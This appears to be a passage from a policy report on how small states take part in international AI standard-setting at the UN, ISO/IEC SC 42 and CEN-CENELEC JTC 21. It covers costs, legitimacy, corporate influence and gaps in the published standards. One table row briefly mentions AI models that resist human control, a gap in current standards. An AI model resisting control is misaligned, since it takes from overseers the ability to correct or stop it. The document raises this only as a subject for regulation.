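### Proposals and posts at the United Nations

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that such a treaty would set out principles and institutions, as the UN's climate convention does, and leave the detail for later. Balakrishnan also suggested that the world may need a body to set common technical standards for AI, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union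 and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development, given the rivalry between the US and China and the money at stake.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, had already argued for a framework convention on the grounds that some risks cross borders and governments may be unable to protect their own citizens without cooperating. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked the Assembly for a common legal framework. Singapore gave the idea a government's backing, though fairly tentatively, since Balakrishnan presented it as one option among several.

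A framework convention would also be slow. Governments agreed on the climate convention in 1992 but did not agree on the 1.5°C goal until 2015. If an AI treaty left its technical detail to later protocols, somebody would need to write that detail in the meantime, and ISO and the Network are already doing so.

Small states have done better at getting posts in the UN's work on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the August 2025 resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. Estonia and El Salvador then became co-chairs of the Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Costa Rica, Estonia and El Salvador each have fewer than seven million people.

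Leading a negotiation gives a state an opportunity to shape the text, because the facilitators write the successive drafts and decide which suggestions to include. The resolution's limit of two panel members per nationality suits small states well, but developing countries of every size wanted a balanced panel, so Costa Rica may not be responsible for that clause. Co-chairing the Dialogue gives less control over a text, because the meeting doesn't negotiate binding commitments and its main written product is the co-chairs' own summary.

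Large countries often accept a small one as chair because it doesn't threaten them, but this also limits what the chair can do. Singapore chaired a UN working group on the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025. *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026) reports Balakrishnan's view that the experience proved consensus is still possible in a divided world. The group ended with a consensus report in July 2025, and governments agreed on a permanent forum to continue its work. A chair who had used the post to push Singapore's own positions would probably have lost the support of Russia or the US.

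### Does setting an agenda count?

None of these coalitions has written a technical requirement for AI. The Call contains no tests, thresholds or reporting forms, and the Paris signatories promised a common framework without drafting one. On a strict reading of the five questions, Norway and Finland have influenced a declaration but no standard.

The choice of which standards get written is often political. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 on quality management because the EU's legislators had put a quality-management duty in the AI Act. Nobody is writing a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, because the Commission has not asked for one. A government that gets a subject chosen for standardisation may therefore affect the final rules more than an expert who improves a dozen clauses.

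The climate case supports this. After governments adopted the 1.5°C goal, companies needed to know what counted as a credible net-zero promise, and in 2022 ISO published net-zero guidelines that use the goal as their reference point. Few of the island states could have sent engineers to write the guidelines, but they had supplied the number that the engineers worked from.

In shipping, by contrast, the Marshall Islands got emissions onto the IMO's agenda but lost the argument over a carbon levy, because states with more at stake took part in negotiating the details. AI looks more like shipping in this respect. The 1.5°C goal was a single figure that can be checked with thermometers. Experts don't agree on how to measure a dangerous AI capability, so a phrase like "rigorous evaluation standards" leaves nearly every decision to the people who write the test.

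The standardised format for publishing evaluation results will be an early test. The declaration doesn't assign the work to anyone, but the Network, which the UK coordinates, is the obvious place for it. Norway is not a member, and Finland has a place only through the EU. Singapore has its own seat but was not on the Paris list of 10 November. Unless Norway and Finland send engineers to whichever group drafts the format, other countries will decide what it contains.

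## Choosing what to adopt and how

In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and another 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. Luxembourg follows this work with 28 national delegates, but neither it nor any other small state can help write most of these documents. For most AI standards, a small government has to decide what to do with a text that other countries wrote.

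### Five possible responses

A national standards body can publish an international standard word for word under its own number, as Slovenia did with ISO/IEC 42001. Such an edition may look more national than it is. In January 2026, SIST (2026) issued the draft European standard on quality management with a Slovene title and a Slovene sentence stating that the text was identical to the European draft. Identical adoption is cheap, and a Slovenian company can show its certificate abroad without explaining it.

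A country can also adopt a standard with national changes, which ISO accepts if the national edition marks and explains them. For example, Norway's editions of the European standards for structural design have annexes with Norwegian values, such as the weight of snow a roof must bear. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, with annexes to ISO standards for particular regions. The paper supports this largely by comparing standards with laws, so it identifies gaps in the standards but not failures in companies.

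An annex for AI might require tests in the local language. But a foreign supplier would have to meet separate requirements for one small market and might decide not to sell there. Norway can also measure its snow, while few AI risks have an agreed local value to put in an annex.

Singapore's main alternative has been the crosswalk, a mapping between two frameworks, such as the one IMDA and NIST published in October 2023 for AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. One outcome in NIST's framework is that an organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. A company that has run AI Verify's fairness test can reuse its records for this. If, for example, 80 out of 100 checks matched, a company that had completed one framework would have 20 checks left to do for the other instead of 100.

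A crosswalk has no legal effect, and somebody has to redo it when either framework changes. The matches can also be loose, because two frameworks may both require a fairness test but not the same one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that don't know which frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. A crosswalk helps with the first problem but not the second.

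A small state can avoid building its own testing laboratories by recognising foreign certificates. In 2021 Finland and Singapore agreed to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for connected home devices, so a manufacturer with one label can get the other without repeating the tests. But mutual recognition depends on the partner's goodwill. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates for medical devices during a dispute over its wider relations with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU, while Switzerland went on accepting EU certificates because its hospitals needed the devices.

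Finally, a government can wait. When a member of parliament asked in 2026 about mandatory content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, answered that testing standards "are still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured. Waiting makes sense when a subject changes quickly, especially if the government uses the time to write and try out its own testing guides, as Singapore did, but it leaves people less protected in the meantime.

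### ISO/IEC 42001 in small states

The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, so all 34 members of CEN and CENELEC normally have to publish a national edition. Twenty of them have fewer than ten million people, including Iceland and Serbia. A list of national editions therefore shows very little about which small states wanted the standard, and nothing about whether their companies use it.

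ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, came out only in 2025. Certifiers who issued certificates in 2024 had to rely on the general rules for auditing management systems, so a buyer should check the certificate's date and the certifier's accreditation.

An EU country that cannot justify offering a particular accreditation service can rely on another member's accreditation body, so Malta doesn't need its own scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. Relying on another body is probably sensible for a country that might have two or three certifiers, though its officials then learn less about how the auditors work.

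For a small firm, most of the cost is its own staff's time. The following estimate is for an imaginary firm with 20 employees, over the three years that a certificate lasts. It assumes that staff cost €500 a day and auditors €1,200 a day.

| Item | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing policies and assessing risks before the first audit | 60 | €30,000 |
| Keeping records up to date in years two and three | 30 | €15,000 |
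| First audit | 6 | €7,200 |
| Two annual follow-up audits | 4 | €4,800 |
| Total | 100 | €57,000 |

That is €19,000 a year, or about 1% of sales for a firm that sells €2 million a year. Audit fees are only a fifth of the total, so a government grant that covered them would leave the firm with most of the bill. A firm already certified for information security under ISO/IEC 27001 would pay less, because the two standards share a template. If this halved the cost of preparation, the firm would save €15,000. Lewis and colleagues caution that the template does not guarantee that similar concepts in different standards fit together.

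ISO/IEC 42001 may also be the wrong certificate. An Estonian firm that sells recruitment software in the EU would need EN 18286 instead, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry the AI Act's presumption of conformity. The EU's July 2026 regulation also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality-management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. A ministry that urges such firms to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could lead them to buy something that only their foreign customers want.

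### When taking part pays

A government can use a simple rule to choose between helping to write a standard and adopting the result. Taking part pays if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the extra chance of changing a provision because the state took part, *L* is the cost of living with the bad version, and *C* is the cost of taking part. If other countries would have fixed the provision anyway, *p* is close to zero.

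Following one project costs €27,500 a year, or €82,500 over three years. Suppose a draft on human oversight would require a second person to check every decision of a high-risk system. In Estonia, 200 small organisations would each spend €10,000 a year on this for five years, so *L* would be €10 million. If an Estonian expert raised the chance of a workable exemption by five percentage points, the expected gain would be €500,000, about six times the cost, so Estonia should take part.

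Now suppose that five companies in Cabo Verde want ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and an awkward clause costs each of them €2,000 a year.

| | Estonia, human oversight | Cabo Verde, ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations affected | 200 | 5 |
| Cost to each per year | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| Cost over five years (*L*) | €10 million | €50,000 |
| Cost of taking part (*C*) | €82,500 | €82,500 |
| Value of *p* needed to break even | 0.8% | 165% |

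Cabo Verde would lose money even if it were certain to get the clause changed, so it should adopt the standard as it is.

Nobody can estimate *p* well, so it is better to start from the break-even figure and ask whether *p* could plausibly be that high. For Estonia, 0.8% seems easy to reach if the exemption has no opponents, and much harder if France and Germany want the strict version. Countries with the same problem can also share an expert. If five countries that each faced Estonia's losses did so, the break-even chance would fall below 0.2%.

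The rule can go wrong if a government counts only what a standard costs companies. A clause that is too weak costs them nothing, but a patient may suffer if a health chatbot gives bad advice in Cape Verdean Creole because the standard required tests only in English. Cabo Verde could prevent much of this harm without changing the standard, by testing the chatbot before buying it. A yearly test of 350 prompts would cost about €7,300, or €36,500 over five years, which is still less than half the cost of following the drafting. *L* should therefore never be higher than the cost of the cheapest local remedy.

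### What small European members can still decide

Small EU and European Economic Area countries have less choice about adoption. Their standards bodies must publish what JTC 21 produces, and once the AI Act applies in a country, its authorities must accept a harmonised standard as a route to compliance. In exchange, these countries can comment and vote on the drafts.

CEN and CENELEC weakened this right when they tried to catch up with their deadlines. In October 2025 their Technical Board decided that JTC 21 drafts that passed public enquiry could be published without the usual final vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that small groups of already active experts would finish the drafts. Two weeks earlier the board had also postponed new proposals unrelated to the AI Act.

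CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. If a draft skips the final vote, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A country that votes yes with a good comment therefore won't see it addressed in the first edition. If Malta has a serious objection, it has to vote no and persuade others to do the same. The small drafting groups also favour countries that had experts in place by autumn 2025.

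Small states can still take part with few resources. Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment during a public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). In slides for governments published by the Council of the EU, JTC 21 recommends that regulators join the national committees that follow its work so that they can see what is coming. Joining might take a Maltese regulator a few days a month.

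Delays also matter to Norway and Iceland because the Commission can write its own "common specifications" for the AI Act if standards are late or inadequate. The two countries can vote on standards in CEN, but not in the committee where EU governments vote on common specifications. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for standards and clearer rules on common specifications, aiming to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Faster standards would protect the two countries' vote, but heavier use of common specifications would mean more rules are made without it.

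### Where the delayed standards stand

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It applies to every sector but covers only quality management, so a company still has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's other requirements.

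| Subject | Document | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

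JTC 21 has also published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which is less urgent for most companies than the one on risk management.

The first postponed rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to harmonised status. If the other standards take as long, and a company needs a year to put a standard into practice, CEN and CENELEC needed to adopt them by the end of August 2026. They missed that date, so many companies will probably have to prepare from drafts.

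Small firms have some protection, because a company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design. According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to governments being slow to set up national authorities. The delay also gives small states that have not finished setting up theirs more time.

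### China's organisation and the US-led coalition

Governments also have to decide whether to join rival groups that may later favour their own rules. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus and Cuba, signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also names Laos as a signatory and reports that WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Serbia, Belarus and Laos are small states, and Cuba is close to the size cutoff.

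The US-led Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains and infrastructure, such as data centres and fibre-optic cables. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*).

Singapore has signed Pax Silica, and MDDI (2026) described its participation as cooperation with international partners "on the basis of mutual benefit". In September 2026 the ministry told parliament that China had invited Singapore to join WAICO, that ASEAN had no position on either group, and that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements with China and international partners (summarised in CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). Kazakhstan has already joined both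 groups, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

Joining could bring benefits that have little to do with standards. IANS reports that President Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, which could matter more to Laos than anything in an ISO standard. The American side's equivalent attraction is access to models, but Pax Silica does not guarantee it. In July 2026, seven months after Singapore signed, a member of parliament asked how the country would keep its access after a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) replied that this access was helpful for specific uses, such as advanced research.

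For now, a small state can adopt the same AI standards whichever group it joins. China and the US both take part in SC 42, and neither group has replaced ISO as the place where countries agree on AI standards. A government that wants to keep its options open should probably cite ISO/IEC documents in its laws and tenders and avoid committing to standards a bloc may write later. This would be harder if either side made access to chips, models or loans conditional on its own tests.

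### How adoption goes wrong

A government can adopt a good standard and still learn nothing about the AI systems its citizens use. Suppose a health ministry accepts chatbot bids only from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covers how the winning company manages AI, and perhaps only in the department named on it. If nobody in the ministry can test the chatbot, officials have no evidence that its advice is safe.

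Based on the figures above, ten bidders would spend €570,000 on certificates over three years and would probably pass some of that on in their prices. The ministry could test all ten chatbots for €73,000. The two checks serve different purposes, since a certified company may be better at fixing the faults that a test finds. But a ministry that can afford only one of them should probably choose the tests.

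Many countries seem to be short of this capacity. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for controlling risks when AI systems are deployed, or for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They relied on public documents, which show more reliably that an office exists than that its staff can run a test, so the actual situation may be worse.

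Copying a law can achieve just as little. A small country outside the EU that copied the whole AI Act would impose duties on developers of general-purpose models. It probably has no such developers, and it would have little power over foreign ones, which could leave its market. It would also need people to enforce the rest of the Act. Lewis and colleagues count ten Irish agencies and departments that supervise products under 20 EU laws covered by the Act, and another nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. A government with two officials working on AI could not staff a system like that.

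Some copied rules would be impossible to follow. If a law requires an independent certificate and no accredited certifier will serve the country, companies must stop selling or break the law. Copied deadlines can also become outdated. A country that copied the AI Act in 2025, with its original dates, would have had rules for high-risk systems in force since August 2026, while the EU has postponed its own.

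## What small-state participation means for legitimacy and content

Suppose Lesotho's health ministry asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its tenders, and a local software firm loses a contract because it has none. The firm's owner might ask why the government should choose its suppliers using a standard that, as far as anyone there can tell, nobody from Lesotho helped write. Political scientists treat this as a question of legitimacy, meaning whether the standard has a good claim to people's acceptance.

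### Three grounds and six principles

Writing about the EU, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that people might accept a rule because they had a say in making it or because it solves their problem. A rule can do the second without the first, as when a committee of ten good engineers writes a test that protects patients in Lesotho without asking anyone there. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added a third reason, the quality of the procedure used to make the rule, including whether it is open, fair and accountable. She argued that a good procedure does little to make up for a missing say or a bad result, while a bad procedure can damage both people's say and the result.

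In November 2000 the WTO's TBT Committee, in which every WTO member has a seat, adopted six principles for international standards. The last column roughly matches them to the three grounds.

| Principle | What it asks of a standards body | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish work plans, drafts and results, and leave time for written comments | Procedure |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without discrimination | Say |
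| Impartiality and consensus | Give them all a meaningful chance to contribute, and favour no supplier, country or region | Procedure |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to the needs of regulators and markets, and to new science | Result |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting other international standards | Result |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries to take part, so that nobody excludes them in practice | Say |

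These principles can decide cases. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness principle in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. Mexico relied on a definition from a body that countries could join only by invitation, so the Appellate Body ruled that the definition was not an international standard and that the United States had no duty to follow it.

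The same reasoning probably applies to guidance from the Network, which has about ten members. SC 42 is open to any country's standards body, so its texts can trigger the duty to use international standards. Lesotho may therefore have to use standards from a committee it could join but can't afford to attend, while guidance from the Network, which never invited it, probably creates no such duty.

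### Who has a say

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for rival organisations. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in. But interviewees said that civil society organisations, small and medium-sized firms, and the Global South were under-represented. Delegations from rich countries were much larger and more active, and Global South countries often abstained from votes.

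The main reason was cost. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. An expert working one day a week would work about 68 days in 18 months. At €500 a day, a country would pay about €34,000 before its expert was much use to it.

Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees for variety and focused on standards for bias in language models. The study is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

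Companies have far more people on the committees. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
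| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group reaches 55% by counting both companies and consultancies. But according to the European Commission, a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts.

Both results could be true of the same committee. A consultant who works alone might well answer "independent". If all 24 consultants did so, companies would make up 38% of the sample and everyone else 62%. Neither count is reliable, though. The sample covers fewer than half of JTC 21's 300 or so experts, and company staff are probably more likely to advertise their work on LinkedIn. The questionnaire's results depend on who chose to reply, and only people with a login can read them.

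Headcounts also don't show how much time each expert has for standards work. One of the Oxford interviewees contrasted experts funded by large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on it, with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

The companies that attend are not always the ones that build the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory found several people from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, while Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. A small state that takes part may therefore meet many people with corporate experience but few who know how a frontier model behaves before release.

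### Whether the procedure is open

ISO has sold ISO/IEC 42001 for about 200 Swiss francs, more than a fifth of Lesotho's annual output per person. Lewis and colleagues explain that standards bodies charge because sales pay for organising meetings and checking texts. But people governed by a rule have an obvious interest in reading it.

Kanevskaia recounts that in 2018 two non-governmental organisations, PublicResourceOrg and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four of CEN's harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. Fortuna (2024) reported that the ruling could curb a lucrative business. On the day of the judgment, CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the texts remained under copyright.

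The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, holding that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, EN 18286 became open to access requests in October 2026, but JTC 21's other drafts and ISO/IEC 42001 did not. Only EU citizens and residents have a right to make such requests, although the institutions may answer other people. So the ruling helps an Estonian firm much more than one in Vanuatu.

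ISO and IEC went to court in December 2024 to protect their own texts. They argued that the Commission should have consulted them and should have considered international standards separately from harmonised ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). This distinction matters because JTC 21 adopts some ISO texts unchanged, so free access to the European edition would also give free access to the ISO text. A judgment in April 2026 confirmed the need for access to harmonised standards.

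The drafting itself remains closed. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else took part or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman's office in July 2025. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the office pointed out that the Court had never decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission answers that such papers are not EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

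The Ombudswoman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and credited the Commission with meaningfully reviewing the finished standards, but suggested ways to push for more openness.

Minutes would probably help absent countries most. If Malta had no expert in the group that rejected a clause, it would need the minutes to learn why and to draft a version that might pass.

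### Whether the result works

Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some firms had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that few other international AI standards were widely used. There are no public data on which companies follow which standards, so nobody can show that those that do build safer systems.

The EU's treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the same standard can suit one country well and another badly. The Commission rejected it for the AI Act partly because ISO and the Act define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. ISO usually defines it in terms of uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on people, but the Commission wanted a standard built around those effects.

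The European Commission could order a replacement for the ISO standard from CEN and CENELEC. Lesotho has no standards body it can instruct to write one, so it has to choose between the ISO version and no standard. The ISO version may still work well for an exporter in Lesotho, because foreign customers recognise the certificate, but the benefit to a patient there is much less certain.

### The argument over one country, one vote

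Defenders of the ISO system have a reasonable case. China has about 2,000 times as many people as Luxembourg, but each country has one vote, and the committee must respond to comments from either. Kerry reports that Chinese participants had little success when they tried to game the system, because the procedures mostly rejected weak proposals. A small delegation with a good engineer can do well under these rules.

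One objection is that equal votes are unfair to people, even if they are fair to states. On paper, a citizen of Luxembourg has a vastly larger share of a vote than a citizen of China or India. The usual reply is that the imbalance does little harm, because SC 42 rarely settles arguments by voting and no country has to adopt the result. This is right, but it also weakens the defence of equal votes, because a vote that rarely decides anything is of little benefit to Luxembourg.

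A more serious objection is that many national experts speak for firms. A company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources also described large firms paying consultants to speak for them in countries where the firms have no office. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Multiple interviewees in the Oxford study described the same practice at ISO and IEC.

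Equal votes may make small countries attractive to companies that want to influence a standard. Two employees of the same company would make up a quarter of a national AI committee with eight members but 2.5% of one with 80, yet each committee casts one vote. The rule that a new project needs experts from five countries doesn't prevent this, because all of those experts could work for the same company.

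Ireland shows how hard it is to judge what small-state participation means for legitimacy and content. It convenes two SC 42 working groups, and employees of large technology companies run both. The convenor of WG 3 works for Huawei, and Faveri and colleagues list the convenor of WG 1, Marta Janczarski, as a national standards officer at Microsoft.

Companies also employ many of the people who understand the subject. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would shut out firms that sell AI systems. Requiring experts to disclose their employers would have much smaller drawbacks. The members' platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, so a Maltese delegate who hears seven people agree can't easily check whether they share an employer.

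Critics also argue that Singapore or Ireland cannot represent Vanuatu or Lesotho, and they seem to be right. Singapore wants other markets to accept its testing firms' reports. Vanuatu, with about 330,000 people and more than a hundred languages, would mostly be buying AI systems. It would need cheap checks that work in Bislama, the creole most of its people share. The Network's language tests covered no Pacific island language.

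A country's size is a poor guide to which other countries can represent its interests. Lesotho's best ally on language is probably South Africa, which has over 60 million people, a post in SC 42 and Sesotho as an official language. On price, Lesotho may have more in common with Nigeria than with Norway, another small state.

Small states can represent one another if they agree on a position first. In the climate talks, the Alliance of Small Island States negotiated as a bloc, so a delegate from Trinidad and Tobago could speak for Vanuatu. No group of small states has authorized Singapore to speak for it in SC 42. The Digital Forum of Small States could try agreeing on a position on one subject, for example by asking its members which languages they want tests to cover.

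The ITU is already a universal forum, with 194 member states. But Fort notes that critics find its procedures too loose and some of its proposals politically motivated, and that several major US companies have left it. Universal membership did not make its standards more useful to the companies that would have to apply them.

### Training and steady money

Standards bodies often respond to complaints that some countries are missing by offering training. For example, when Singapore hosted SC 42 in April 2026, ISO ran a workshop for 15 countries. It is unclear whether such events lead to contributions, because nobody appears to have published how many participants later submitted a comment or joined a drafting group. ISO could count this fairly easily from its own records.

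The limited evidence isn't encouraging. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees rarely mentioned the standards bodies' courses as a useful way to learn the process. Several wanted small, continuing grants for academics and people from the Global South instead, but the study found few such grants. A five-day workshop also covers only about 7% of the 68 days a newcomer might need.

Long-term funding seems to work better. The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that industry tends to outnumber in European standards work. The grants cover every subject, not only AI.

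| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU funding a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group responsible for quality and risk management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Has led the inclusiveness task group since 2023 |

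Three of the four have become active, and two hold leading posts. This shows that steady funding can get people into a committee and keep them there, but it doesn't show that they changed the text. ETUC's grant is about twice the €187,500 a year estimated earlier as the cost to a small state of holding one drafting post. A donor that wanted Pacific islands to have a say could probably fund one shared post for less than ETUC receives.

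### What the standards contain and what they leave out

The standards might look different if small states participated fully. Comparing what these states have asked for with what ISO and IEC have published is one way to guess how.

| Subject | Who pressed for it | What the published standards offer |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods for chatbots | Singapore | A general overview of AI testing, with the parts on red teaming and on prompts still in drafting |
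| Tests in many languages | Singapore, through the Network | No language tests in ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Testing products in use | Singapore | ISO/IEC 42001 has companies assess effects on people, by their own methods |
| Incident reporting | Norway, Finland and others, in the September 2026 Call | ISO/IEC 42001 includes a plan for telling users about incidents, but no shared reports between governments |
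| Access for outside evaluators | The same group | Nothing in either standard |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The same group, without any figures | None |
| Loss of control | Norway's prime minister, among others | ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how people take control of automated systems, not models that resist it |

Most of these requests are about how AI is used, and none is unique to small countries. A hospital in Germany also needs to know whether a chatbot works in Turkish. Small states notice such gaps sooner because they buy nearly all their AI from abroad and their people often speak languages that developers neglect.

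Ethics and fundamental rights also have a weak place in the published texts. According to Lewis and colleagues, ISO and IEC bar their committees from addressing legal compliance to avoid creating trade barriers, and material on rights and ethics ends up in technical reports, which contain no requirements. They also expect weaker European voices to lose influence when JTC 21 adopts ISO texts, because experts from around the world wrote them.

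The largest gap is that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894 sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For example, a standard could require an outside body to check a model's safeguards before release if the model completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. Suppose the set has 40 independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would still pass more than half of them by luck in about one run in five, and a model with a true rate of 55% would pass half or fewer in about one run in three. With 400 tasks, the 45% model would pass more than half only about 2% of the time. A committee could therefore make the measurement much more reliable by adding tasks, but it would still have to agree that one-half is the right threshold, which is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

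The committee's procedures make that judgement unlikely. Fort points out that SC 42 responds to proposals from its members rather than setting its own agenda. Consensus also favours texts about process. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's first chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards organisations tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

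Including more small states probably wouldn't have changed this by much. When Singapore proposed a testing specification, it ruled out setting numbers, which probably helped the proposal pass. Large states haven't filled the gap either. The Commission has requested no standard for general-purpose models, and the companies set their own thresholds.

Fort thinks thresholds suit a small group of like-minded governments, the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety. These governments have a similar tolerance for risk, but Singapore is the only small state among them. A country such as Estonia or Vanuatu could be harmed by an attack that used a frontier model, yet would have no direct say over the threshold meant to prevent it.

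Small states could propose a project to test whether SC 42 would take the subject on. Australia, Finland, Germany, Ireland and Singapore all signed the September 2026 Call and take part in SC 42. Together they could supply the five experts a new project needs, but there is no public sign that they have tried to propose one.

### Does wider participation slow or weaken standards?

Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought that efforts to include more people had slowed the work. They said that some newcomers couldn't attend regularly, so different people kept arriving and reopening questions that the group had nearly settled, and that other newcomers misunderstood the procedure. The interviewees' account is believable, since they were there, though experienced members may also see any late objection as a delay.

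SC 42's output gives little sign that adding members has slowed its work overall. Kerry counted 17 published standards and reports in March 2024, after about six years of work. By July 2026 the total was 44, and the committee had gained about ten voting members since Kerry's count. The two counts may use different rules, and many of the new documents were under way before the new members joined. Still, the total would probably not have risen this fast if the larger membership were seriously slowing the committee.

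JTC 21 has tried the opposite approach. From October 2025 it used small groups of experienced experts to finish late drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for handling comments. A year later only one of the main standards, EN 18286, had been harmonised, and the rest were still in development. Narrowing the group may have saved time on each draft, but participation was evidently not the only cause of delay. The Commission's review in February 2025 had found problems with how detailed the drafts' requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

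Delay also hurts small firms. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. One of the three is chief executive of a company that sells AI testing, but the estimate is consistent with the EU's decision to postpone its own deadlines.

Adding countries can weaken a standard's text because the standard then has to suit more legal systems. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" of thumb for fairness in hiring. If an employer accepts 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, the ratio is 70%, which is under 80% and may indicate discrimination. One of the Oxford interviewees said that deploying a system built to this rule would be illegal in the UK. A standard that has to suit both countries will therefore probably describe how to choose a fairness measure without naming one.

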